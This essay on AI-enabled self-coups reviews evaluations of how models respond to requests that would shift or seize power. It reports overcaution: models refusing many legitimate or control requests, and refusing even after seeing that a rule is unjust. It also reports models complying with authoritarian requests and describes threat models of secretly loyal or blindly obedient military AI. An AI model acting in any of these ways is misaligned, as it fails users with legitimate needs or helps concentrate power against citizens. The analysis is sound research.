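A president who sends troops to close parliament needs them to obey. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people's reluctance to follow unlawful orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history, and that advanced AI could remove it. Some AI developers now have rules against helping anyone take power illegitimately, and researchers have begun to test how models respond to requests for such help.

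### Replacing the people a coup needs

Even a dictator relies on soldiers to supply force, civil servants to carry out his decisions and workers to keep the economy running. Any of them may refuse, as some soldiers in Seoul did in 2024. If AI systems could do these jobs, a leader could replace the people with systems that obeyed only him. This scenario assumes AI much more capable than that of 2025. It would surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, and it could control robots that replace soldiers.

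Forethought also warns that the head of an AI company could make its systems secretly loyal to himself, or that a few people could keep the most powerful systems for their own use. A sitting leader may not need to do either, because he could make his demand in public. On episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, Davidson said that a head of state could openly demand that military AI follow the commander-in-chief, and argue that drones have never checked whether an order is legal. Davidson thought that a loyal tenth of these systems could be enough if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

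Replacing people with AI would also change whom a leader needs to convince that he is defending the constitutional order. Leaders now need what Davidson called "plausible ideologies and justifications" to win supporters for each step. A leader with obedient AI would have fewer people to convince. But if military AI could refuse illegal orders, the paper suggests, officers could use other AI to write justifications that persuaded it to support a coup.

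In one invented scenario, a head of state uses AI to attack his own country's infrastructure and blames a foreign power. On that pretext he invokes emergency powers, and he eventually dissolves the legislature. The scenario illustrates the danger but is not evidence that the plan would work.

Governments would presumably ask whom a robot army obeys before buying one. The authors partly accept this objection. They expect strong pressure to make AI in the armed forces and the civil service follow the law, and they do not think it would be loyal to one leader by default. But they reply that leaders have the motive and the authority to push for obedient systems, and that a war or another crisis could rush the decision. It is also hard to specify in advance what a system should do when authorities disagree about what is legal.

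Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, asked why other people could not use AI to stop the coup. Davidson replied that a leader who decides how the state's robots behave has an advantage over his opponents, who cannot install their own software on the robots. This argument is persuasive for equipment that the government controls but weaker for an office where people still work alongside AI, and Davidson agreed that those people might be able to substitute a system of their own.

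The first half of the argument fits past self-coups well, since whether they succeeded depended on military support. The second half is a forecast about the technology and how carelessly governments would adopt it. Davidson put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent but called the number "very made up".

Chatbots and coding assistants can draft decrees, but they do not replace an army. Drafting was not the obstacle in the cases where the details are known. Yoon's defence minister and the officials behind the Reichstag Fire Decree each had their texts ready within days, so a model's refusal to write them would hardly have caused a delay. Refusals would matter more for work that normally takes many people, such as mass surveillance, because the model would be replacing officials who might have refused.

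### What the developers' rules say

Forethought recommends that developers write rules against coups into the documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's document for its Claude models is *Claude's Constitution*, in which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends Claude to have. They say that the text plays a crucial role in training.

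According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, Anthropic's constitution for Claude instructs it to refuse to "help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic makes the request. The constitution compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. The rule is therefore meant to give the model the reluctance that Davidson and his co-authors fear will be lost when AI replaces people.

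A rule against helping people take power illegitimately is hard to apply when a leader claims to be defending the constitutional order. The model has to judge that claim to decide whether the leader's actions are illegitimate.

OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec. According to the summary in *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's position is that its models should not erode civic participation. Cancelling an election clearly erodes it, but it is less clear that dismissing the judges of a constitutional court does.

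Forethought also proposes the simpler rule that AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone break it. This would cover Fujimori's closure of the Senate, but much less of Indira Gandhi's emergency, because most of it had formal approval.

Filan worried that such a rule could also be too strict, since the United States began with an illegal break from Britain. Davidson conceded that a naive version might lock in too much, and suggested that a system could instead predict how Supreme Court judges would rule if they were acting in good faith. That is reasonable in a country with independent judges, but where a leader has already replaced the judges, as Bukele's party did in El Salvador, the system would have to decide for itself what good faith requires.

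### Requests that state an authoritarian aim

Only testing can show whether a model follows its developer's rules. In *The Dictatorship Eval*, the political scientist Hall tested five models on 138 scenarios in March 2026. He based the scenarios on the methods of past authoritarian governments, such as mass surveillance and disinformation. Some involve companies instead of governments, so the test covers much more than self-coups. Other language models scored each answer from one to five, and Hall counted a score of four or more as resistance.

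Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. xAI's Grok 4 complied with half, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80 per cent. In one of the examples closest to a self-coup, Grok designed a court reform that would end judicial independence "while appearing to modernize the judiciary".

Models detect an authoritarian purpose less often when the request does not state it, and a president who sincerely believes he is saving the constitution would not describe his request as authoritarian. The results for direct requests are therefore close to a best case.

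The scores are provisional because Hall had not yet compared the automated judges with human raters. He also tested the models as an ordinary user would, and he acknowledges that his results cannot show what a model would do for officials or a developer's own staff, who might have special access.

Hall also asks whether models should refuse these requests at all. One view is that elected governments and courts should decide how officials use a tool, and that a private company should not be able to overrule them through its model's refusals. The same request can describe ordinary administration or repression, depending on facts the model does not have. This argument is strong in a lawful emergency. If Portugal's government had asked for help drafting its pandemic measures, which parliament had authorised, a refusal would have obstructed a democratic decision. But the argument depends on parliament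 and the courts still being able to control the government, and a self-coup is an attempt to end that control.

Hall thinks both sides are partly right. He wants developers to first make models better at understanding what they are helping to build. He then wants democratic institutions, regulation and contracts to determine when a model should act on that understanding.

### Requests that only shift power

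PowerBench uses much milder requests. The researchers had language models write 576 messages in which a user asks for help with a goal that would change who holds power, in settings from family life to diplomacy. They added 192 control requests that would not shift anyone's power but that a cautious model might still decline. They sent all 768 to 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones. The table gives the average refusal rate, the share of requests that the models declined.

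| Type of request | Who gains and who loses | Refusal rate (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-empowerment | The user gains power and nobody loses any | 3.1 |
| Disempowerment | Someone else loses power and the user gains none | 14.5 |
| Power grab | The user takes power from someone else | 23.6 |
| Control | Nobody gains or loses power | 20.3 |

All 24 models refused power grabs most often and self-empowerment least often among the three types of request that shift power. The refusal rate for power grabs was six percentage points higher than the sum of the other two rates, so models seem to react to the combination of one person's gain and another's loss as well as to each separately.

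AI models refused 13.8 per cent of requests for help taking power from an individual and 41.3 per cent of requests for help taking it from a whole society. Refusals of the control requests showed no such increase, so the size of the target seems to matter specifically when someone would lose power. This is encouraging with regard to self-coups, because they take power from a whole electorate.

Two other results are less encouraging. A leader who attempts a self-coup is already powerful, but models were only somewhat more likely to refuse users who were already dominant, and the effect was detectable only when the researchers combined all three types of power-shifting request. Models also refused requests about government more often than average, but the control requests showed a similar, statistically uncertain tendency, so models may just be warier of political subjects.

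PowerBench does not measure how often models would refuse to help with an actual self-coup, because none of its requests involves illegal or harmful means. In one, a recent doctoral graduate asks how to become the official who will set the terms of a national research archive, terms that until now needed a vote of all its contributors. A refusal might help to protect that vote, but applying for such a post is lawful. It is therefore unclear whether refusing 41 per cent of requests like this is too much or too little. An order to arrest the speaker of parliament would give a model much more reason to refuse.

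The test also has technical limits. Martorell and colleagues recorded only the first answer to a single message and switched off the models' reasoning, the step in which a model works through a problem before answering. In a preliminary check of eight models, switching reasoning on lowered refusals on average. One automated judge graded all the answers and counted partial help as help. It agreed with the majority of human raters on 88 per cent of a sample of 60.

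In another version of the test, the user claimed to be an AI agent, a program that acts on its own. This roughly doubled the odds that models refused requests that would shift power. If that pattern lasts, it could be a small obstacle to the kind of coup that Forethought fears, in which AI systems do much of the work. But the researchers point out that it also gives an agent a reason to pose as a human. A leader who controlled every system involved could avoid the obstacle.

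PowerBench leaves out users' reasons for wanting power, because a stated reason would test whether the model finds that reason legitimate. This makes the comparison between types of request cleaner, but it also means PowerBench cannot show whether claiming to defend the constitutional order makes a model more willing to help.

### Refusing the people who resist

Refusals can also protect a government from its citizens. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including American and Chinese ones, with political requests that differed in a single respect. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse help with an activity in China than with the same activity in a foreign or fictional country.

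The models were also more likely to refuse requests to mobilise people than requests that only expressed an opinion, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research found a similar pattern in Chinese censorship, which often tolerates criticism but suppresses posts that could help people act together.

Liu and colleagues cannot tell whether Chinese regulation, the training data or the developers' own choices produced the pattern. They also warn that the overall gap between Chinese and American models depends on which models a study includes. Comparisons within each model are more reliable because the request stays the same. These comparisons matter for self-coups because public protest helped bring down Serrano in Guatemala, and a model that refuses to help organise a peaceful protest, whatever its cause, is most useful to the person already in power.

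In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) studied a related failure, in which models refuse to help people evade rules that do not deserve obedience. They used a language model to generate 1,290 requests from users who want to break a rule. In the control cases, the rule is just and properly applied. In the others, the rule is unjust or absurd, someone applies it unfairly, the user has a good reason for an exception, or the authority behind it is illegitimate, for instance because it seized power unlawfully or exceeded its jurisdiction.

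The researchers tested 18 model versions from seven families. The models gave practical help in only 24.6 per cent of the cases where the rule did not deserve obedience, compared with 4.2 per cent of the control cases. In the other 75.4 per cent, they refused outright or offered sympathy and legal alternatives instead of the help requested. They helped most often against an illegitimate authority, in 32.9 per cent of cases. In one such case, a journalist under authoritarian censorship received useful advice from one model and a refusal from another.

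After a self-coup, people loyal to the constitution may have to break the leader's orders. In Guatemala, judges and journalists had to spread a court ruling despite censorship, and some members of South Korea's parliament climbed a fence to reach the vote on lifting martial law. A model that refused to help either side would still favour the leader, because he has officials and police working for him.

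Some of the refusals were probably justified. An automated check found that 57.4 per cent of the cases where the rule did not deserve obedience required knowledge that is dangerous in itself, such as how to defeat a security system. But the models also refused 59.6 per cent of the remaining cases, so danger is at most a partial explanation. Only 24 of the study's 128 cases of illegitimate authority involve a national government, so it provides less evidence about governments than its subject suggests. It also includes only injustices that a moderate observer would recognise immediately, whereas people usually disagree about a self-coup on its first day.

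Making models more willing to help would not solve the problem. Grok 4 helped in 58 per cent of the cases where the rule did not deserve obedience, more than any other model, but also in 33.5 per cent of the control cases. The GPT-5.4 models helped in no more than 10.8 per cent of the cases where help was justified. In Hall's test, GPT-5.4 resisted every direct authoritarian request, while Grok complied with half of them. Each model treated rulers and the people resisting them in much the same way. In PowerBench, models that often refused one type of request also tended to refuse the others, including the controls.

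General caution is only part of the explanation. Pattison and colleagues found that Claude and Gemini were better than the others at considering whether a rule was legitimate, although no model both helped often in the deserving cases and helped rarely in the control cases. Models also discussed the possible flaw in the rule in more than half of their refusals, so they often refused even after identifying why the rule might not deserve obedience.

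Their results also hint at how models might respond to a president who claims to be defending the constitution. The models had only the user's description to go on, and they helped far more often when it portrayed the authority as illegitimate than when it portrayed the rule as just. A president who says parliament has betrayed the constitution is also describing an authority as illegitimate, and the model may be just as unable to check. He might therefore get more help than he would without the claim. But he would be asking for far more than a way around a rule, and models might treat a head of state differently from a censored journalist. A direct test would send each model the same request twice, for example to draft an order suspending parliament, and include the claim only once.

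## Which warning signs an AI could detect in a request

On 3 December 2024, the day President Yoon declared martial law in South Korea, his chief bodyguard, Lee Kwang-woo, asked ChatGPT about "martial law", "declaration of martial law" and "dissolution of the National Assembly". According to Gizmodo's *Investigators Say South Korean President’s Bodyguard Asked ChatGPT About ‘Martial Law’* (2025), investigators placed the query at 8.30 p.m., two hours before Yoon's announcement. If they are right, Lee probably knew what was coming. His lawyer did not deny the query but said Lee made it after the declaration.

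The Korea Times' *3-year prison term finalized for ex-PSS chief for obstructing Yoon's arrest* (2026) reports that Lee's two-year prison sentence became final in November 2026. The sentence is for obstructing the investigators who tried to detain Yoon in January 2025, so it does not settle when Lee typed the question.

The time of the search matters because the wording reveals little. The Korea Times (2024) reported that "martial law" was the most-searched term on Google in South Korea on 4 December, with more than two million searches in 24 hours. A journalist who had just heard the announcement would have wanted to know whether a president can dissolve the Assembly, and might have typed exactly what Lee typed. A journalist checking a rumour could also have typed it at 8.30 p.m.

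ChatGPT could safely have told all of these people that the president has no power to dissolve the Assembly. That answer would have helped the journalist, and a bodyguard who knew about the plan would have learned that it was illegal. Requests to draft or organise something are better evidence of a self-coup than general questions about the law.

### Where each sign is visible

Only some of the eight moves that recur in past cases would be visible in a request for help. The table sorts the signs by what a model would need to see to detect them.

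| Where the sign is visible | Examples | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| In the draft itself | No end date; parliament barred from meeting; courts excluded | The user may be writing a novel or copying an old decree |
| By checking the draft against the constitution | A ground that the emergency clause does not list; no role for the body that must approve | The constitution may be unclear |
| Across several tasks | A decree, an arrest list and a count of free prison places | Each task can be routine, and the model may see only one |
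| Only in outside facts | An invented threat; ministers left out of a meeting; a court case against the leader | The user can omit or misstate them |

South Korea's decree would have been easy to recognise from its text, because the *Martial law proclamation by the Martial Law Commander, Army General Park An-Soo* (2024) bars the National Assembly from acting and has no end date. The constitutional law blog I-CONnect notes that its wording closely resembles that of decrees issued by authoritarian governments in the 1970s and 1980s, which a model trained on those texts might detect. The model would also need information about what followed the earlier decrees, since many German newspapers in 1933 found the familiar wording of the Reichstag Fire Decree reassuring.

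Checking a draft against the constitution is more reliable, because the model can quote the provision and the user can look it up. It would also catch honest mistakes. The Star's *Yoon claims martial law decree was miswritten, ex-defence minister denies it* (2025) reports that Yoon blamed the decree's wording on a copying error. The defence minister's lawyer replied that there had been no mistake and that the two men had intended to ban political activity. A model that compared the decree with Article 77 could have pointed out the problem whichever account was true. After such a warning, it would have been hard for anyone who issued the decree to blame a copying error.

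The check is less useful where the law is unclear, because the answer may depend on how the user asks. In October 2026 President Lee Jae-myung defended his decision to let the head of a new investigation agency attend cabinet meetings by posting an answer from Google's Gemini that described the objections as unconstitutional. OhmyNews' *이재명 AI 답변에 보수야권 "대통령을 제미나이로 바꾸자"* reports that the opposition lawmaker Na Kyung-won accused him of asking a biased question and posted a Gemini answer that supported the opposing view. Lee's office said he had used AI only to check facts, according to UDN's *李在明稱「我問過Gemini」作施政答辯 反對派：乾脆讓AI做總統* (2026). Whether a leader can ban parliament from meeting is a much easier question, because many constitutions address it directly.

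A model checking only the text would also have missed most of what was wrong with India's 1975 emergency. The proclamation cited a ground that the constitution then allowed, and it left parliament open. At most, the model would have flagged the need to check whether the cabinet had approved it.

### Signs spread across tasks

A self-coup requires many small jobs besides the decree. In February 2026 a South Korean government task force reported that about 3,600 soldiers and police officers had cooperated with martial law, and described what civilian agencies had done. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *군경 외 정부기관도 국회 해제 의결 이후 ‘불법계엄 유지’ 시도* (2026), the national security office told the foreign ministry to send other governments messages justifying martial law. A coast guard official, acting without authority, offered staff and the use of police cells to the martial law command.

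Most of these jobs look harmless on their own. Diplomats, for example, often explain their government's decisions abroad. Lawyers for Park Sung-jae, the justice minister who had prison space checked, said he had only performed routine duties, according to Financial News (2025). Special prosecutors searching the Supreme Prosecutors' Office found a document on which courts would try cases under martial law, according to Seoul Shinmun's *특검, 대검 ‘계엄 재판 관할’ 문건 확보* (2026). Prosecutors might need such a document to prepare for a self-coup or to do their jobs under lawful martial law.

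Other tasks are suspicious on their own. The defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, testified that he wrote a note for the finance minister about setting up an emergency legislative body, The Korea Times reported. An AI asked to plan such a body would have good reason to ask what would happen to the existing parliament. The interior minister relayed orders to cut the power and water of at least five news organisations, according to JURIST's *South Korea court sentences former minister to prison*, though martial law ended before anyone carried them out. A request to help cut off a news organisation's water would also be suspicious, because it is hard to think of a lawful emergency that requires it.

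A model would need access to requests from several ministries to connect the routine jobs. A company that supplied the whole government could in principle link them, but a democracy should be reluctant to permit that much monitoring of officials' work. A leader could also defeat the monitoring by giving each ministry a different model. Linking requests within one user's account is easier to justify, and would be enough if one aide asked for the decree, the arrest list and the prison count.

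Models can also miss an obvious warning sign. In the hardest version of Hall's test, the user asked for an ordinary programming change to software whose code made its authoritarian purpose clear. All five models almost always complied. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social credit database, which scores citizens' behaviour, without questioning its purpose. In one of the rare refusals, Claude Opus 4.6 would not improve code for identifying and disrupting political dissidents. An official who asked a model to repair the software behind an arrest list would therefore probably get help, even if the model would have refused to write the list.

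### Signs that only outside facts reveal

A model can know that the cabinet must deliberate on martial law, but it has to take the user's word that every minister was notified. According to The Korea Herald's *Court sentences Yoon Suk Yeol to 5 years in prison* (2026), Yoon's lawyers argued that the crisis had left no time to notify them all. The court replied that the law has no exception for urgency, and that the reasons Yoon gave would not have prevented him from contacting the other ministers anyway. A model could have warned him about the rule beforehand, but it could not have checked whether he followed it.

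People at the scene may know little more. Joo Jin-woo, a former prosecutor who had been Yoon's legal secretary, was one of the 18 members of Yoon's party who voted to lift martial law. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *추경호 ‘국회 계엄해제 방해’ 재판서 주진우 “계엄 직후, 위헌·위법 판단 불가능했다”* reports his testimony that he had too little information that night to judge whether martial law was lawful. He testified at the trial of Choo Kyung-ho, the party's former floor leader, who is accused of obstructing the vote, so he had an incentive to make hesitation look reasonable.

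Joo's account is believable about the danger, because he could not have known what intelligence the president had. But no intelligence could have made it lawful to ban the Assembly's activities. A model would be in much the same position, so it should be cautious in judging whether an emergency exists but can be much more confident about what the constitution allows in one.

### A worked request

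Suppose an aide to the president of an invented republic asks a model for a decree suspending the legislature "to save the constitution". The aide says the opposition has blocked the budget for four months and supplies a draft.

The republic's constitution allows a state of emergency only during an invasion or an armed uprising, and only if the cabinet agrees in writing. The president may then take the measures needed to meet the threat. The legislature stays in session, must approve the emergency within seven days and can end it at any time. The emergency expires after 30 days unless the legislature renews it, and the courts can review every measure.

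| The aide's draft | Conflict with the constitution | A lawful version |
|---|---|---|
| "To save the constitution from those who have paralysed the state, the president declares an emergency." | A blocked budget is not an invasion or an armed uprising | Names the invasion or uprising, says where it is happening and records the cabinet's decision |
| "The legislature is suspended until order returns." | The legislature must stay in session | Calls the legislature to vote within seven days and confirms that it can end the emergency |
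| "The president may make any law by decree." | The president may take only the measures needed to meet the threat | Lists the measures, such as a night curfew in two named districts |
| "No court may hear a challenge to this decree." | The courts can review every measure | Confirms their power of review and gives detainees access to a judge |
| "This decree takes effect at midnight." | The emergency has no end date | Expires after 30 days unless the legislature renews it |

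The lawful version does not suspend the legislature, so the model cannot give the aide what he asked for by improving the wording. If the only problem is the budget, no emergency decree would be lawful. The model could instead help him draft a compromise or a temporary budget, or explain whether the constitution allows an early election.

The phrase "to save the constitution" should not affect the check, because a sincere president and a dishonest one would both use it, and it does not make the second clause lawful. The aide's reaction to the corrections is better evidence. If he copied an old decree without thinking, he will probably accept them. If he asks the model to put the suspension back, that shows he wanted it. But he might accept the lawful draft and add the suspension himself.

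Whether a request for help dissolving a legislature is a warning sign depends on the country. Peru's president may lawfully dissolve Congress in some circumstances, so a model that refused every such request would sometimes refuse to help with a lawful act. The model therefore needs to check which constitution applies and whether the president has met its conditions for dissolution.

### What several signs are worth together

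A calculation with invented numbers shows how far signs like these can raise suspicion. Suppose that one in every 1,000 requests for help with emergency measures comes from someone preparing a self-coup, and that each sign appears in 90 per cent of self-coup requests and 5 per cent of lawful ones. Each sign present then multiplies the odds of a self-coup by 18 (90 divided by 5). The table applies this to a million requests, assuming that one sign does not make another more likely among requests of the same kind.

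| Signs present | Self-coup requests | Lawful requests | Chance that a request is for a self-coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before looking for signs | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| One | 900 | 49,950 | About 2% |
| Two | 810 | 2,498 | About 25% |
| Three | 729 | 125 | About 85% |

A single sign is almost worthless as proof that a user is preparing a self-coup, because lawful requests are much more common. A model that declined every request with a missing end date would turn away about 55 lawful users for each person preparing a self-coup.

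The three signs are not independent, so together they are weaker evidence than they seem. A novelist who wants a realistic coup decree will ask for one with no end date, no parliament and no courts. A careless official who copies a decree from a dictatorship will also include all three. If half of the lawful requests with the first sign also have the second, and half of those also have the third, about 12,500 lawful requests would have all three. The chance that a request with all three signs is for a self-coup would then be between 5 and 6 per cent, instead of the 85 per cent calculated by assuming independence.

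The share of requests that come from people preparing a self-coup matters just as much. If it were one in 100,000, three independent signs would also give a chance of between 5 and 6 per cent that a request came from such a person. The share among the general public is probably lower still, since Goldsmith's count averages about two self-coups a year, while millions of people may ask about martial law in a single day. The share would be much higher for a model that a president's office uses to draft decrees. Accurate information that it is being used in such an office would help the model.

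The calculation estimates what the user intends, not whether the draft is lawful. If the constitution forbids closing parliament, a decree that closes it is unlawful even if the president means well. The model can therefore object to the closure without accusing anyone of planning a self-coup.

### Four possible responses

Explaining the law is the safest response and suits almost everyone who asks, but it will not stop someone determined to break it. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘윤석열 체포 방해’ 경호처 전 간부들도 1심 실형* (2026) reports that the Presidential Security Service's legal officer repeatedly told its leaders that they had no grounds to block Yoon's arrest warrant, and they blocked it anyway. The court later cited these warnings as evidence that the leaders knew they were breaking the law. A model's written explanation could serve as the same kind of evidence, and an official who wanted to refuse an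 order could show it to his superiors.

The model can also ask who can end the measure. The question takes seconds to answer, so it is reasonable to ask even when there is only one weak sign. If the user says "parliament, by majority vote" but the draft suspends parliament, the model can point out that a suspended parliament cannot vote. If the user says "only the president", the measure has a serious weakness but is not necessarily illegal, since Article 16 of the French constitution gives the president that decision. The user can lie, but the lie helps them only if it is consistent with the draft.

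Drafting the decree with safeguards gives an honest government what it needs, but a dishonest one gets a well-written curfew to which it has to add only one sentence about parliament. A South Korean case shows how hard it is to judge partial help. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun passed on an order to send troops to the National Assembly, but has testified that he then held them back. According to Yu (2026), in *Special prosecutor indicts ex-Capital Defense Command brigade chief*, President Lee Jae-myung met and encouraged him in March, but a special prosecutor later charged Cho with insurrection for relaying the order.

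What a model leaves out therefore matters more than how much it writes. The invented aide's decree could be useful in a real uprising if the suspension were removed, but no part of an arrest list of opposition leaders is harmless.

The model should decline when the unlawful part is the purpose of the request, as with the aide's suspension of the legislature or an order to keep members from voting. Its response should identify the provision the request conflicts with and offer a draft of what that provision allows. Without a reason for the refusal, an honest official won't know what to correct and may think the model avoids the whole subject of emergencies, which would be bad during a flood or an invasion.

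The best response to the aide's request probably combines these. The model would decline to write the suspension and the ban on court challenges, explain why, and ask whether there is an invasion or an uprising. It would draft an emergency decree only if he said there was one.

### Whether a company's model may refuse an elected government

The objection that a private company should not overrule an elected government came up in early 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the US government use the company's models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Hall recounts that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the refusal an attempt to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

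Yoon similarly defended his own powers in his closing statement in January 2026, telling the judges that a president's use of emergency power cannot be an insurrection, as reported in Dong-Ilbo's *‘사형 구형’ 尹, 90분 최후진술 “계엄은 비상벨…특검 광란의 칼춤”* (2026). If that were true, neither a model nor a court would have grounds to question a presidential decree.

A company should not use its model to block a tax, a border rule or a curfew that it dislikes, because voters can replace the government that adopted them. That argument is much weaker when a president wants to close parliament, because the same voters also elected parliament. A model that helped him would side with one elected institution against another. The constitution is a better guide than the company's opinion, and a useful test is whether parliament and the courts could still reverse the measure. Under that test, a model would help with many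 harsh measures but decline a few mild ones that parliament and the courts could not reverse.

If an AI refuses to draft a decree, the government can still use its own lawyers or another model, so the refusal is much weaker than a veto. This becomes less true as governments rely more on AI. If AI systems ran the police computers and delivered the orders, a company that controlled their refusals could paralyse a lawful government. The company might also write its rules to suit a politician it favoured. Parliaments therefore have good reason to decide by law how models in government should respond to unlawful orders, and companies have good reason to publish their rules until parliaments do.

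Even this test does not always give a clear answer. In Poland in 2026, each side claimed that the other had unlawfully taken control of the Constitutional Tribunal. A model asked to draft an order for either side could set out both sides' legal arguments and supporting rulings, but it would have no good basis for deciding which judges were legitimate. Declining to choose could still favour whoever controlled the Tribunal's building.

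The other serious risk is obstructing a government in a real emergency. The aide's lawful version took no longer to draft than the unlawful one, so in most emergencies the safeguards add little delay. Ukraine and Portugal kept parliament involved in real emergencies. If an attack prevents members from meeting and the constitution allows the president to act first, a decree can take effect at once and require their vote as soon as they can meet.

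Some constitutions do not provide for the danger a government faces. A model that strictly followed such a constitution might refuse a necessary measure that parliament would have approved. An occasional wrong refusal is tolerable for drafting, which officials can do themselves, but would not be for an AI system that ran a country's air defences or hospitals.
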